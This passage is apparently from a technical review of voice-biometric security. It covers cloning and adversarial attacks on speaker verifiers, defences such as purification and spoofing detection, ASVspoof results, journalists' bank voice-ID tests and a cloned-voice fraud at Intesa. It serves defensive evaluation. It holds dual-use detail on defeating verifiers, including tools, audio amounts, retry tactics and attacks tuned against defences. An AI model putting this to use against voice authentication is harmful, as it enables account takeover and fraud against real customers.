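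Attackers can also replace some segments of a real recording with synthetic speech, making a *partial fake*. Kamel and colleagues describe work from 2025 in which both people and speaker recognition systems were highly susceptible to these fakes, although the tests did not include noisy conditions.

### How a cloning system uses a verifier

Voice cloning lets an attacker produce any words in the victim's voice. *Text-to-speech* cloning generates the speech from written text, while *voice conversion* changes the voice in the attacker's own speech but keeps the words. An attacker can use either to answer a new prompt, so changing the phrase gives much less protection against cloning than against replay.

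A cloning system has to represent what makes a voice recognisable, and verification research had already produced a network that does this. In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built Google's cloning system from three separately trained networks.

1. A *speaker encoder* turns a few seconds of the victim's speech into an embedding of 256 numbers. It has the same LSTM design as Google's GE2E-trained verifier for free speech, and it trained on the same amount of data.
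2. A *synthesiser* reads the text and produces a mel spectrogram. It receives the embedding at every step along with the encoded text.
3. A *vocoder* turns the spectrogram into a sound wave.

The encoder's weights stay fixed while the synthesiser learns. For each training recording with spectrogram $x$, the synthesiser $G$ receives the transcript and the embedding $e(x)$, and tries to rebuild the spectrogram:

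$$\hat{x} = G(\text{text},\, e(x)), \qquad L = \|\hat{x} - x\|_2^2 + \|\hat{x} - x\|_1$$

The loss has no term for speaker similarity, but the transcript contains nothing about the voice, so the synthesiser can reproduce the voice only by using the embedding. When the attacker supplies new text, the voice stays much the same, so the output's embedding tends to lie close to the victim's voiceprint. Training the encoder for verification also helps the attacker, because the encoder learns to give a speaker similar embeddings despite different words and background noise. Some other cloning systems include a loss that directly rewards synthetic speech whose embedding is close to the original's.

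The clone lacks any feature of the voice that the embedding leaves out, and a verifier that uses the same embedding can't detect the difference. People can hear some of what is missing. On a scale from 1 to 5, listeners rated the similarity of two real recordings of one person at 4.67, and of two different people of the same sex at 2.25. Clones of people who were not in the synthesiser's training data scored 3.28 for similarity to the real person. Accent accounted for part of the loss, because the encoder was trained only on North American speech and most of the test speakers were British.

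### Cloned voices against verifiers

Early speaker verifiers often accepted even crude voice clones. In a 2015 study described by Kamel and colleagues, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cloned voices using a voice-morphing tool and a few minutes of each victim's speech. The verifiers accepted 80–90% of the attempts, and people recognised the fakes only about half the time. Verifiers in that period generally used Gaussian mixtures or i-vectors rather than recurrent networks.

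The closest test of an LSTM verifier came six years later. In *Hello, It's Me*, Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021) limited the attacker to public tools and less than five minutes of the victim's speech. They tried several cloning systems, many of which worked poorly on people outside the systems' training data. They kept the best two, which were a public version of the system by Jia and colleagues and a voice converter called AutoVC. AutoVC passes the attacker's speech through a narrow layer that removes most of the speaker's characteristics, then adds the victim's. Both tools use a GE2E-type LSTM encoder.

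One of the targets, the open-source program Resemblyzer, is also an LSTM trained with GE2E. It was trained on the same public speech collections as the encoder in the text-to-speech tool, so the attack and the verifier measured voice similarity in very similar ways. The study covered 90 speakers and reports success rates of 50–100% for cloning against modern speaker recognition systems. Clones may succeed more often when their encoder is closely related to the verifier, so results on Resemblyzer alone might overstate the danger to other verifiers.

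The commercial tests partly resolve that doubt. They targeted Microsoft Azure, WeChat and Amazon's Alexa, whose makers don't disclose whether their models are recurrent. Given a handful of attempts, synthetic speech passed at least once as 60% of the speakers. Because this is a share of speakers rather than of attempts, a builder could lower it by limiting attempts. If the handful were five independent attempts with equal chances, each would need only about a 17% chance of success, and a limit of three would reduce the 60% to about 42%. Some voices are probably easier to clone than others, so a limit would help less. WeChat's own limit was six attempts a day.

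Cloned voices often fooled people too. In a survey, 200 participants could tell a clone from the real speaker about 50% of the time when the voice was unfamiliar, and nearly 80% of the time when they knew it. In interviews with 14 unsuspecting people, synthetic speech deceived the large majority.

*Foice*, a 2024 attack by Jiang and colleagues, generates a voice from one photograph of the victim's face and needs no sample of their speech. It uses the correlation between the shape of a face and the sound of a voice. According to Kamel and colleagues, it often passed speaker verification on WeChat and Azure, though they give no success rate. A photograph can't reveal habits of speech such as rhythm or accent, so the result suggests that these services gave such habits little weight, or that their thresholds were fairly loose.

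A synthetic voice can match a real person's even if it wasn't cloned from anyone. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) compared 60 voices generated from written descriptions with recordings of roughly 1,100 professional voice actors. With the threshold at the equal-error point, ECAPA-TDNN matched 16.7% of the generated voices to an actor, and another encoder matched 11.7%. ECAPA-TDNN scored these false matches higher than a typical pair of real recordings of the same person. It also matched about half the clones of people who weren't among the actors to one of the actors.

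A few accidental matches are unsurprising with that many people enrolled, and the chance of matching a specific actor would be far lower. No designed voice matched on both encoders, so the matches probably depended on quirks of each network rather than a real likeness.

### Systems tuned for high security

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested cloned voices against a threshold strict enough that only 0.01% of ordinary impostor attempts would pass. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source tools, giving each tool 20 minutes of real speech per person.

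| Cloning tool | Type | Speech the tool normally needs | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Text-to-speech | 1–5 minutes | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Text-to-speech | 0.5–2 minutes | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | Voice conversion | 10–30 minutes | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Hong and colleagues used an ECAPA-TDNN verifier that they trained themselves on VoxCeleb, although the paper refers to commercial verification systems. The network isn't recurrent, and it was tested on Mandarin, on which public speaker models also did poorly in the VoxAging tests. A verifier trained on Mandarin might have resisted better. The results also come from 20 minutes of speech, so they don't show how often a clone made from 30 seconds would pass.

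Hong and colleagues don't report the false rejection rate, but their numbers allow a rough estimate of a stricter threshold's effect. If the three tools' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the acceptance rates fit a threshold of about 0.58 and a standard deviation of about 0.12. Raising the threshold to 0.70 would still accept about 43% of the Bert-VITS2 clones. It would also probably reject roughly half of the genuine recordings, since two recordings of the same person typically scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.80 would reject almost all genuine users while still accepting about one in six of the clones.

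The false acceptance rate of 0.01% covers only ordinary impostors, so it gives very little indication of how often cloned voices would be accepted. The scores of good clones overlap with those of the real person, so no threshold can separate them. More accurate embeddings would help only if they captured a feature of the voice that cloning tools fail to reproduce.

### Is cloning the more practical threat?

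Kamel and colleagues conclude that cloning is a more practical threat than adversarial perturbation. Their comparison rates the two as follows.

| | Cloning | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | None needed | Full access needed |
| Ease of use | High | Low |
| Survival when played aloud | Moderate | Very low |
| Difficulty for listeners to notice | Low | High |

The ratings for access are too favourable to cloning. FAKEBOB and QFA2SR both worked without access to the target model's weights. QFA2SR needed recordings of the victim, but a cloning tool needs those too. An attacker who has no recording of the victim may do better with a perturbation, provided the service returns scores and allows thousands of queries.

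A much stronger argument for cloning is that it takes less work. QFA2SR requires several substitute models and a new computation for each recording, whereas cloning tools come ready to use. Hong and colleagues list training times of about ten minutes for GPT-SoVITS and two hours for Bert-VITS2 and RVC. Commercial cloning services cost between $0.73 and about $645 a voice. An attacker can use a finished clone to generate any sentence, while most perturbations work only on the recording they were computed for.

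The survey's rating of "very low" for perturbations played aloud doesn't fit the success rates in its own list of attacks, such as 85% for PhyTalker and 50% for TimbreAdv, or QFA2SR's results on voice assistants. Kamel and colleagues argue that tiny timing errors spoil a perturbation that changes each sample by less than 0.002, but that argument applies only to the quietest perturbations.

There is little direct evidence about how well cloned voices survive playback. Hong and colleagues gave their clones to the verifier as audio files. The results of Wenger and colleagues presumably include some playback, because Alexa listens through a microphone, but their headline figure combines Alexa with the other services. Sahidullah and colleagues describe an older test that played synthetic and converted speech to a verifier through loudspeakers. The verifier accepted this speech more often than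 replayed recordings of the victim, especially when the loudspeaker was good. There is also a physical reason to expect clones to survive playback. People can only use the product in rooms that leave a voice recognisable, but those rooms need not preserve the tiny changes used in adversarial audio.

A fair comparison would play both kinds of attack to the same verifier, with the same victims, through the same loudspeaker and at increasing distances. Cloning probably has an advantage when the audio is played over the air, but nobody has yet measured it this way.

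How easily a listener would notice the attack depends on whether they know the victim's voice. Wenger and colleagues' participants did no better than guessing with clones of unfamiliar voices, so rating cloning as easy to notice seems unjustified. A bank agent has usually never heard the customer before. A perturbed recording keeps the attacker's own voice. A relative of the victim would notice this at once and the agent would not, but recordings that still work after playback often have audible noise. A good clone would therefore probably make a stranger on the phone less suspicious than a perturbed recording would. Software has a better chance of catching clones because synthesis leaves traces in the sound, although detectors often miss traces from tools they were not trained on.

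The survey's overall judgement seems right for an ordinary criminal who has some recordings of the victim, mainly because cloning is cheap and flexible and takes little skill. It is less clearly right for a skilled attacker, who can combine cloning with perturbation. Many of the clones that Hong and colleagues' verifier rejected probably scored only slightly below the threshold, and a small perturbation could push those over it. *Malacopula*, a 2024 attack that Kamel and colleagues describe, similarly uses a single filter to bring synthetic speech closer to the victim's voiceprint. A system that resists most clones and most perturbations in separate tests could therefore still accept perturbed clones.

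## Adding defences and measuring what they stop

A defended system can clean a recording, check it for signs of perturbation, test whether it is live human speech, and score it with a network trained to resist attacks. Each defence works against only some attacks. Cleaning doesn't stop a good clone, which contains no perturbation to remove, and a detector of synthetic speech may miss a perturbation added to a real person's voice. A builder who expects several kinds of attack therefore needs several defences, and each one makes its own errors on genuine users.

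### Cleaning the recording

*Purification* processes every recording before the verifier scores it, to destroy any perturbation while keeping the voice. It can work because a perturbation relies on thousands of tiny changes that all push the score the same way. Random disturbance breaks up that coordination but degrades the voice about as much as ordinary noise does.

Most recent purifiers use a *diffusion model*, a network trained to remove noise added to clean speech. The purifier adds a little noise to the incoming recording, and the model then removes that noise, ideally along with the perturbation.

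In *MDD*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a purifier of this kind called the mask diffusion detector. It blanks out random square patches of the mel spectrogram and adds noise to the rest. A diffusion model then removes the noise and fills in the patches, guided by a transcript from a speech recogniser. A vocoder turns the result back into sound for the verifier. The model trains only on clean speech, so it doesn't need examples of attacks.

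The test used an ECAPA-TDNN verifier and 50 steps of PGD.

| Purifier | EER, no attack | EER, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 73.2% |
| Noise only, no patches blanked | 6.0% | 19.2% |
| 10% of the spectrogram blanked | 4.0% | 18.0% |
| 25% blanked | 6.2% | 17.6% |
| 50% blanked | 18.8% | 27.6% |

With 10% of the spectrogram blanked, the purifier cut the EER under attack to 18.0%, a large improvement that still left the verifier performing poorly. It also nearly tripled the EER on ordinary speech. The blanking, which gives the method its name, made little difference under attack.

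The paper's comparison with other purifiers is hard to trust. An older diffusion purifier called DAP had an EER of 31.2% on unattacked speech in these tests, but only 1.65% in a later paper from the same group. The most likely reason is that DAP was trained differently for the two papers.

In that later paper, *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) first determined whether diffusion purification protects a system mainly by adding noise or by removing it. A 50-step PGD attack with momentum raised ECAPA-TDNN's EER from 1.25% to 69.35%. AudioPure, a standard diffusion purifier, brought it down to 3.85%. Adding AudioPure's noise without removing it brought the EER down to 4.05% in about a tenth of the time, so the noise provides nearly all the protection.

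Their own purifier keeps the noise but learns part of it. For a recording $x$ the output is

$$\hat{x} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\;x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;\varepsilon(x)$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is just below 1 and $\varepsilon(x)$ mixes random noise with noise that a network chooses for this recording. In training, the network sees a genuine recording and an attacked copy of it. The loss is low when both, after purification, have embeddings close to the original's. The network thus learns noise that leaves genuine speech where it was and pulls attacked speech back.

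With this purifier, the EER under attack was 4.45%, and the EER on ordinary speech rose only from 1.25% to 1.75%. The success rate of FAKEBOB, the attack that estimates gradients from scores, fell from 76.6% to 3.4%. The network was trained on attacks against ECAPA-TDNN but also protected three other verifiers, none of them recurrent. Purifying and scoring five seconds of speech takes about 0.07 seconds on a server GPU.

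Plain random noise at a suitable volume did almost as well as the learned noise. Its EER was slightly lower under attack (3.80%) but higher on ordinary speech (2.95%), so learning the noise mainly benefits genuine users.

Purified speech sounds bad. In the plain-noise version of the defence, the added noise had roughly 170 times the power of the perturbation it masked. A system should therefore keep the original recording for human listeners and for the spoofing detector, since the added noise could hide the traces used to detect spoofing.

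### Detecting a perturbation

A purifier can also be used to detect attacks. The system scores the recording before and after purification and flags it if the two scores differ by more than a set amount. Genuine speech should score about the same both times, whereas an attacked recording should score lower after purification because the perturbation that raised its score has been removed.

Bai and colleagues' mask diffusion detector caught 98.0% of attacks this way when set to flag 10% of genuine recordings, and 96.9% when set to flag 5%. The learned-noise purifier caught 96.6% when set to flag 1%.

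The attacks in these tests were computed on the same verifier that the detector uses. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* points out that a perturbation computed on another model may shift this verifier's score much less and so go undetected. On that paper's large set of attacks, most of them played aloud, a score-shift detector missed 30% of the attacked recordings.

The paper's alternative ignores the verifier and learns what genuine speech is like. A pretrained speech model, wav2vec 2.0, turns each recording into a list of features, and the detector fits the smallest sphere that holds most of the genuine examples:

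$$\min_{R,\,c}\; R^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\ \|f(x_i)-c\|^2 - R^2\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the feature list, $c$ the centre and $R$ the radius. The detector flags anything outside the sphere. It needs no attacks for training, so it can't become tied to particular ones.

The detector also flags genuine speech from unfamiliar sources, which falls outside the sphere too. A detector trained on audiobooks flagged 8.0% of genuine audiobook speech and 65.7% of genuine celebrity interviews. The final version gives each layer of the speech model its own sphere and trains on both collections, making their features more similar. It flagged 2.6% of the genuine audiobook speech and 19.9% of the interviews, and missed 11.2% of the attacks. Rejecting a fifth of genuine speech would be unacceptable in most products, so a builder would have to adapt this detector to the product's own microphones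 and rooms.

The detector may partly have been recognising playback, since most of the attacked recordings had passed through a loudspeaker and a phone, while the genuine ones came straight from the two collections. Recognising playback would still help against attacks played aloud, but less against perturbed files. Testing the detector on genuine speech played through the same loudspeakers and phones would show whether it was relying on playback.

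### Judging whether speech is live

A *spoofing countermeasure* is a separate detector that classifies speech as either live and human or replayed, synthesised or converted. It works without identifying the speaker. A replay has passed through an extra microphone and loudspeaker, and often a second room, which all alter the sound. A vocoder leaves small irregularities in the waveform. Engineers train the countermeasure on labelled examples of genuine and spoofed speech, and it then scores each new recording.

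The main public test is *ASVspoof*, a series of challenges that began in 2015 with synthetic and converted speech. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) traces the shift from statistical synthesis to replay and then to neural deepfakes. ASVspoof 5 is the newest edition, according to *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026).

ASVspoof 5 has no replay task, although the 2021 edition did. The organisers' overview, *ASVspoof 5* (2024), describes a single combined task on synthetic and converted speech. A good ASVspoof 5 score therefore doesn't measure how well a system detects recordings played from a phone, so builders need to test that separately.

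*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 53 teams. The speech comes from almost 2,000 volunteers who read audiobooks on their own equipment, whereas earlier editions recorded about 100 people in studios. The organisers split 32 kinds of attack so that the 16 in the final evaluation were all new to the detectors. Seven of those 16 add a perturbation meant to fool the countermeasure, the verifier or both. Teams could train only on the supplied data in the *closed* condition, but could also use large pretrained speech models in the *open* condition.

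The main measure for stand-alone detectors weighs the two errors:

$$D = 1.9 \times \text{(genuine speech rejected)} + \text{(spoofed speech accepted)}$$

*SZU-AFS Antispoofing System for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) gives the assumptions behind the weight of 1.9: spoofs make up 5% of recordings, and accepting one is penalised ten times as heavily as rejecting a genuine recording. The weight is therefore $\tfrac{1}{10}\times\tfrac{95}{5}$. A system that accepts everything scores 1.

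The score depends heavily on the assumed share of spoofs. A detector with a 5% rate for each type of error scores 0.145 here, far better than no detector. If only one recording in a thousand were a spoof, the weight would be 99.9 and the same detector would score about 5. It would then do about five times as much damage as having no detector, because it would turn away so many genuine users.

Pretrained models helped a great deal. Four of the five best open-condition detectors also scored samples of 6,000 recordings from older collections, which shows how well they generalise.

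| Test recordings | Lowest and highest EER of the four |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthetic and converted | 16.3–26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, with phone transmission | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6–14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from the internet | 6.9–14.7% |

The detectors did worse on the older attacks, even though those attacks are cruder. The detectors had evidently learned features specific to one collection, including how its genuine speech sounds. Mixing training sets helped somewhat. With the best mixture, a single detector had an EER of 12.65% over 14 test sets, but its EER on individual sets ranged from 1.6% to 25.9%.

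New attacks weren't always the hardest to detect. In the closed condition, the detectors did worst on MaryTTS, an old system that joins recorded fragments of speech, probably because the fragments are real and only the joins are artificial. Detectors with pretrained models caught MaryTTS easily and had the most trouble with YourTTS, which clones a voice from a short sample.

Compression causes errors on genuine speech. Some audio codecs now use neural networks that leave traces much like a vocoder's, so a detector can mistake an honest caller's speech for synthetic speech. Encodec, one of these codecs, was the hardest condition for the detectors. As these codecs spread, traces of neural processing will become weaker evidence of fraud.

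A detector can also rank recordings well and still fail in use because of its threshold. The best detector in the open condition scored every recording between 0 and 1, so at the organisers' preset threshold of $-\ln 1.9$, or about −0.64, it would have accepted every spoof. The threshold suited log-odds scores, and converting the detector's scores to that form largely fixed the problem. A builder who installs someone else's countermeasure has to check that its scores suit the threshold before relying on its published error rate.

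### RawNet2

RawNet2 is the clearest example of a recurrent model that has remained in use in this field. Jung and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for text-independent speaker verification, and Tak and colleagues adapted it a year later to detect spoofing.

The network takes about four seconds of raw waveform as input instead of mel bands. A bank of filters splits the sound by frequency, and a stack of residual convolutional blocks condenses about 60,000 samples into a few dozen steps. A GRU then processes those steps in order, and the network uses the GRU's last output. The GRU tends to forget earlier steps, but this matters little because the convolutions make the sequence so short.

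RawNet2 can be used as a speaker model or as a countermeasure by changing only the end of the network and the training labels. The speaker model produces an embedding and learns to ignore everything except the voice, whereas the countermeasure produces a score for genuine against spoofed speech and should ignore whose voice it is.

Recurrent networks still contribute to good countermeasures, mostly as one part of a larger combined system. The ASVspoof 5 organisers used RawNet2 and AASIST as baselines for stand-alone detection. AASIST, which replaces RawNet2's GRU with a network that compares points across time and frequency, did better, and 27 teams beat both baselines in the closed condition. But the winner of the closed contest for complete systems combined RawNet2 and AASIST detectors, and the best open-condition detector included an LSTM among the classifiers it ran on top of a large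 pretrained model.

### Training the verifier on attacks

The last defence the audio meets is the verifier itself. *Adversarial training* computes attacks against the network during training and adjusts the weights to resist them:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell_\theta(x+\delta)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the most harmful small change to a recording, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that even this change does little harm. The attacks have to be recomputed at every step because the network changes.

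Jati and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*. Their main network, a small convolutional one with 219,000 weights, identified speakers from a closed set of 251 audiobook readers. They used a larger time-delay network only to study transfer, and neither network was recurrent. Each training batch was half clean speech and half attacked speech, with samples in the attacked half altered by up to 0.002. The table gives the share of recordings that the network identified correctly.

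| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner, limit on total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| On FGSM attacks | 82% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty on sharp changes in output | 96% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| On ten-step PGD attacks | 92% | 73% | 43% | 9% |

Training on PGD examples was the only defence that worked against PGD, and it lowered accuracy on clean speech by only two points. Training on the one-step attack lowered accuracy on clean speech and even against that same attack. Adding white noise to the training speech didn't help either.

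The 43% figure looks reasonably reliable. Accuracy was about 48% against ten attack steps, 45% against 20 and 43% against 100, so more steps would probably have reduced it little further. The protection is narrow, however. The network had learned to resist attacks that limit the change to each sample, and its accuracy fell to 9% against an attack that instead keeps the total size of the change small.

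*Adversarial regularization for end-to-end robust speaker verification* (2019), an earlier attempt to defend verification, reports that training with FGSM examples lowered the EER by a relative 30% on attacked speech and 19% on clean speech. Those gains came on the small TIMIT collection, where extra training examples of any kind may help. Given the results in the table, resistance to a one-step attack like FGSM is also weak evidence that a defence works.

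The method should work for an LSTM in principle, but ten extra passes per batch, each processing the frames one by one, would make training very slow. It is also unclear how well the protection would extend to speakers who enrol later, because Jati and colleagues tested only speakers from the training set. Purification is easier to try because it does not change the verifier's weights.

### Judging the verifier and countermeasure together

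Suppose that clones pass a verifier 80% of the time, and that a countermeasure misses 10% of them. If the two kinds of error are independent, a clone gets past both with probability

$$0.80 \times 0.10 = 0.08$$

or 8%. Separate tests can't confirm this figure. Out of 100 clones, the ten that the countermeasure misses might all be among the 20 that the verifier rejects anyway, in which case none gets in. Or they might all be among the 80 that pass, and then ten get in.

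Hard cases raise the share of clones that get past both the verifier and the countermeasure. A clone made from clean recordings with a good tool tends to be closer to the victim's voice and have fewer artefacts. Suppose half the clones are like this, and they pass the verifier 95% of the time and the countermeasure 18% of the time. For the other half, the rates are 65% and 2%. The averages are still 80% and 10%, but 9.2% of all the clones now get past both, compared with the 8% found by multiplying the averages.

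Attackers do more damage than hard cases because they choose what to send. One who uses only the better tool succeeds 17% of the time, even though the system is unchanged. An attacker can also alter a clone to fool both checks at once. ASVspoof 5 includes clones treated with two filters, Malafide to fool countermeasures and Malacopula to fool verifiers. The 80% and 10% figures no longer apply to audio optimised in this way. Countermeasures have been defeated, and Kamel and colleagues call existing ones largely reactive.

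Adding a countermeasure can also make the system reject more genuine users. If the verifier rejects 3% of them and the countermeasure rejects 2%, the system rejects up to 5%.

A countermeasure's own EER is a poor guide to its value, as *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022) explains. A detector that catches only clumsy fakes adds little to a verifier that would have rejected them anyway. *t-DCF* (2018) instead proposed a single cost for the detector and verifier together, based on the errors of both and the assumed shares of strangers and spoofs. Several detectors from the 2017 challenge changed rank when the paper rescored them this way. It also found that if one attempt in a thousand were a spoof, the best detector of 2015 would have given a cost of 0.1661, compared with 0.1660 for a perfect detector. Nearly all of that cost came from the verifier's ordinary errors.

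That measure needs separate scores from the two parts. The *a-DCF*, which ASVspoof 5 uses for complete systems, needs only the final decision:

$$A = 1.58\,P_{\text{genuine rejected}} + 0.16\,P_{\text{stranger accepted}} + 0.84\,P_{\text{spoof accepted}}$$

A system that accepts everyone scores 1. One that rejects 2% of genuine speakers and accepts 1% of strangers and 4% of spoofs scores 0.067. The weights suit a spoofing challenge but not every product, because accepting all strangers would add only 0.16 to a system's score.

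*ELEAT-SAGA* (2026) describes a simpler option, a single EER that treats both ordinary strangers and spoofs as speakers to reject. The result depends on how many of each the test contains, and it can hide the fact that a system which rejects every stranger stops almost no cloned voices.

The best complete system in ASVspoof 5 scored 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.07 in the open one, where lower is better. It ran twelve countermeasures alongside one verifier, which may be too much computation for a phone. *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024), whose overall scores match the winner's, breaks them down by attack. In the open condition, the score was 0.037 on the easiest attack to stop and 0.197 on the hardest, YourTTS. The YourTTS score matters more to a bank than the average, because an attacker can choose which attack to use. The contest for complete systems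 also left out recordings compressed with Encodec, on which the stand-alone detectors had done worst.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Most of the purification and detection results above come from tests in which the attacker didn't know about the defence and computed the perturbation on the verifier alone. In *adaptive testing*, the evaluator assumes that the attacker knows the defence and attacks the verifier and defence together. If the defence is a purifier, the attacker backpropagates through the verifier and then the purifier to the recording. With a detector, the attacker tries to raise the speaker's score without triggering it.

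Bai and colleagues ran such a test on several purifiers in front of ECAPA-TDNN, with 50 steps each time.

| Purifier | EER, no attack | EER, attack on the verifier alone | EER, attack on verifier and purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Learned noise, simply added | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |
| Learned noise, one diffusion step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
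| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Plain noise looked like the best defence until the attacker took it into account. Learned noise that was simply added did even worse under the same kind of attack. The recordings that defeated it had almost no effect on the verifier alone, which had an EER of 1.20% on them, so the attack had worked on the purifier rather than the verifier.

The figures near 10% are encouraging, but they may be too low. AudioPure's protection comes almost entirely from its noise, and it behaved almost exactly like plain noise in the ordinary test, so it is odd that it resisted the informed attacker four times as well. The denoising stage may have made the gradient harder to follow, which would weaken the attack without making the defence any stronger. An evaluator could check this by computing the attack through the noise alone and trying the result on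 the full purifier. Averaging the gradient over many draws of the noise would also help the attacker, much as averaging over rooms helps an attack played aloud. Fifty steps were also too few for the attack to reach its limit, even without a defence, since the bare verifier's EER rose from 69% at 50 steps to 81% at 200.

The defences described here sort as follows.

| Defence | Did the attacker know about it? | Result |
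|---|---|---|
| Learned noise with diffusion steps; AudioPure | Yes | Weakened but still useful, EER 9–11% |
| Plain noise; learned noise simply added | Yes | Failed, EER 42–53% |
| Adversarial training on PGD | Yes, the attacker had the hardened weights | 43% correct against PGD, 9% against Carlini–Wagner |
| Mask diffusion detector | No | EER 18.0%, an optimistic figure |
| Sphere detector for attacks played aloud | No | Missed 11.2%, also optimistic |
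| ASVspoof 5 systems | Partly, the attacks targeted such systems in general | Worse on most perturbed clones |

Adversarial training gets through the basic form of the test almost automatically, because the defence is part of the network whose gradient the attacker follows. Jati and colleagues left for later work any attacks designed specifically to break it. The ASVspoof organisers prepared their recordings in advance, so no attack could target a particular team's system. No defence in the table has fully passed an adaptive test, if passing means keeping the error rate under attack close to the rate without one.

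### What a test report should contain

Someone deciding whether to trust a defended system should be able to find the following in its test report:

- the versions of the verifier and every defence, with thresholds that the testers fixed before seeing the test recordings;
- the share of genuine users the whole system rejects, with each defence switched on and off, for each kind of microphone, phone line and codec it will meet;
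- the share of ordinary strangers it accepts;
- the share of replays, clones and perturbed recordings that get past all the checks together, counted directly and not multiplied from separate tests;
- results for each attack and cloning tool, including tools that the builders of the countermeasure had never used, with the worst result as prominent as the average;
- results on speech from a different source than the training data;
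- for perturbations, the size limit, the number of steps or queries, and evidence that more of them would not have raised the success rate;
- the same attacks computed with full knowledge of the defences, and a description of what the testers tried in order to break each one;
- the assumed share of attacks among all attempts, and the cost given to each error, behind any combined score;
- the delay and computing power that the defences add.

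## Deciding how far to rely on a voice match

Even with a thorough test report, an operator has to decide what callers can do once their voice matches. Journalists have tested three live phone services, and each accepted a voice that wasn't the customer speaking.

### Tests on live phone services

In 2017 Dan Simmons, a reporter for the BBC programme *Click*, opened an account with HSBC and enrolled in its voice ID service. His non-identical twin, Joe, then phoned the bank and imitated him. Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system* explains that callers had to give account details and a date of birth, then say "My voice is my password". The system rejected Joe seven times and accepted him on the eighth. He could then see balances and recent transactions and was offered transfers between accounts, but he couldn't withdraw money.

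Computer Weekly's *HSBC voice authentication tricked by twins* points out that HSBC's publicity had compared the uniqueness of a voice to that of a fingerprint. After the test, the bank acknowledged that twins have similar voiceprints and promised to review ways of making the system more sensitive. It also said that voice ID had significantly reduced fraud and was more secure than PINs, passwords and memorable phrases.

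The number of attempts allowed is at least as worrying as the resemblance between the twins. An imitator with an 8.3% chance on each independent attempt has a 50% chance of getting in within eight attempts and a 23% chance within three. Joe may also have improved with practice, which an early lockout would have prevented. A *Click* researcher failed 20 times in 12 minutes on his own account, and the system still let him try again.

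Joseph Cox tested Lloyds Bank in 2023 with a clone of his own voice, as he describes in Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*. He made the clone for free by recording about five minutes of speech and uploading it to ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. He then phoned the bank, typed in his date of birth and played the cloned voice from his computer. The bank's system rejected the clone several times, but accepted it after he made some adjustments, including having it read a longer text so that its rhythm sounded more natural. He could then see his balances and recent transactions and transfers.

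Lloyds replied that voice ID was optional and only one layer of its security. The bank said it was deploying countermeasures against synthetic voices, but had not seen anyone use one to defraud its customers. It also said that voice ID had led to a significant fall in phone-banking fraud.

The third test, also in 2023, targeted Centrelink, which handles welfare payments in Australia. Nick Evershed, a journalist at Guardian Australia, got into his own self-service account with a clone of his voice. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reports that the free cloning tool needed only four minutes of audio. The caller also needed a customer reference number, which Centrelink prints on its letters. According to YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition*, someone with access to an account can see payment records and bank details, and order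 replacement healthcare and concession cards.

Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, called voice recognition a "highly secure authentication method". The agency said it continually scanned for threats and applied extra tests when customers used the system in unusual ways.

The account holder took part in each of these tests, so the attacker had the necessary personal details, and the two people who cloned their own voices could make as many clean recordings as they liked. A criminal would have to find both the details and the recordings. The tests show that attacks on these services were possible, but one success after an unplanned number of failures is very weak evidence of how often a criminal would succeed.

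The personal details also gave less protection than one might expect from a second security check. Relatives usually know a person's date of birth, and data breaches have exposed many birth dates. A customer number on discarded mail is only slightly harder to get. These details identify the account, but knowing them is weak evidence that the caller owns it.

### Frauds on people

The largest reported losses from cloned voices come from attacks that deceive a person instead of a speaker verifier. In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows an investigation by the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, the chairman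 then took a call from someone who sounded like a senior lawyer he knew personally. Next he received emails that seemed to come from the lawyer's firm and listed the accounts to pay. He asked the finance director to make the transfers.

The fraudsters obtained €95 million. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that the callers used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Authorities in several countries helped to recover roughly €53 million, and about €36 million is still missing. Neither Reuters nor Il Post mentions a voice-matching system. The fraudsters had to convince the chairman, and besides the cloned voice they relied on urgency, a plausible transaction and forged messages.

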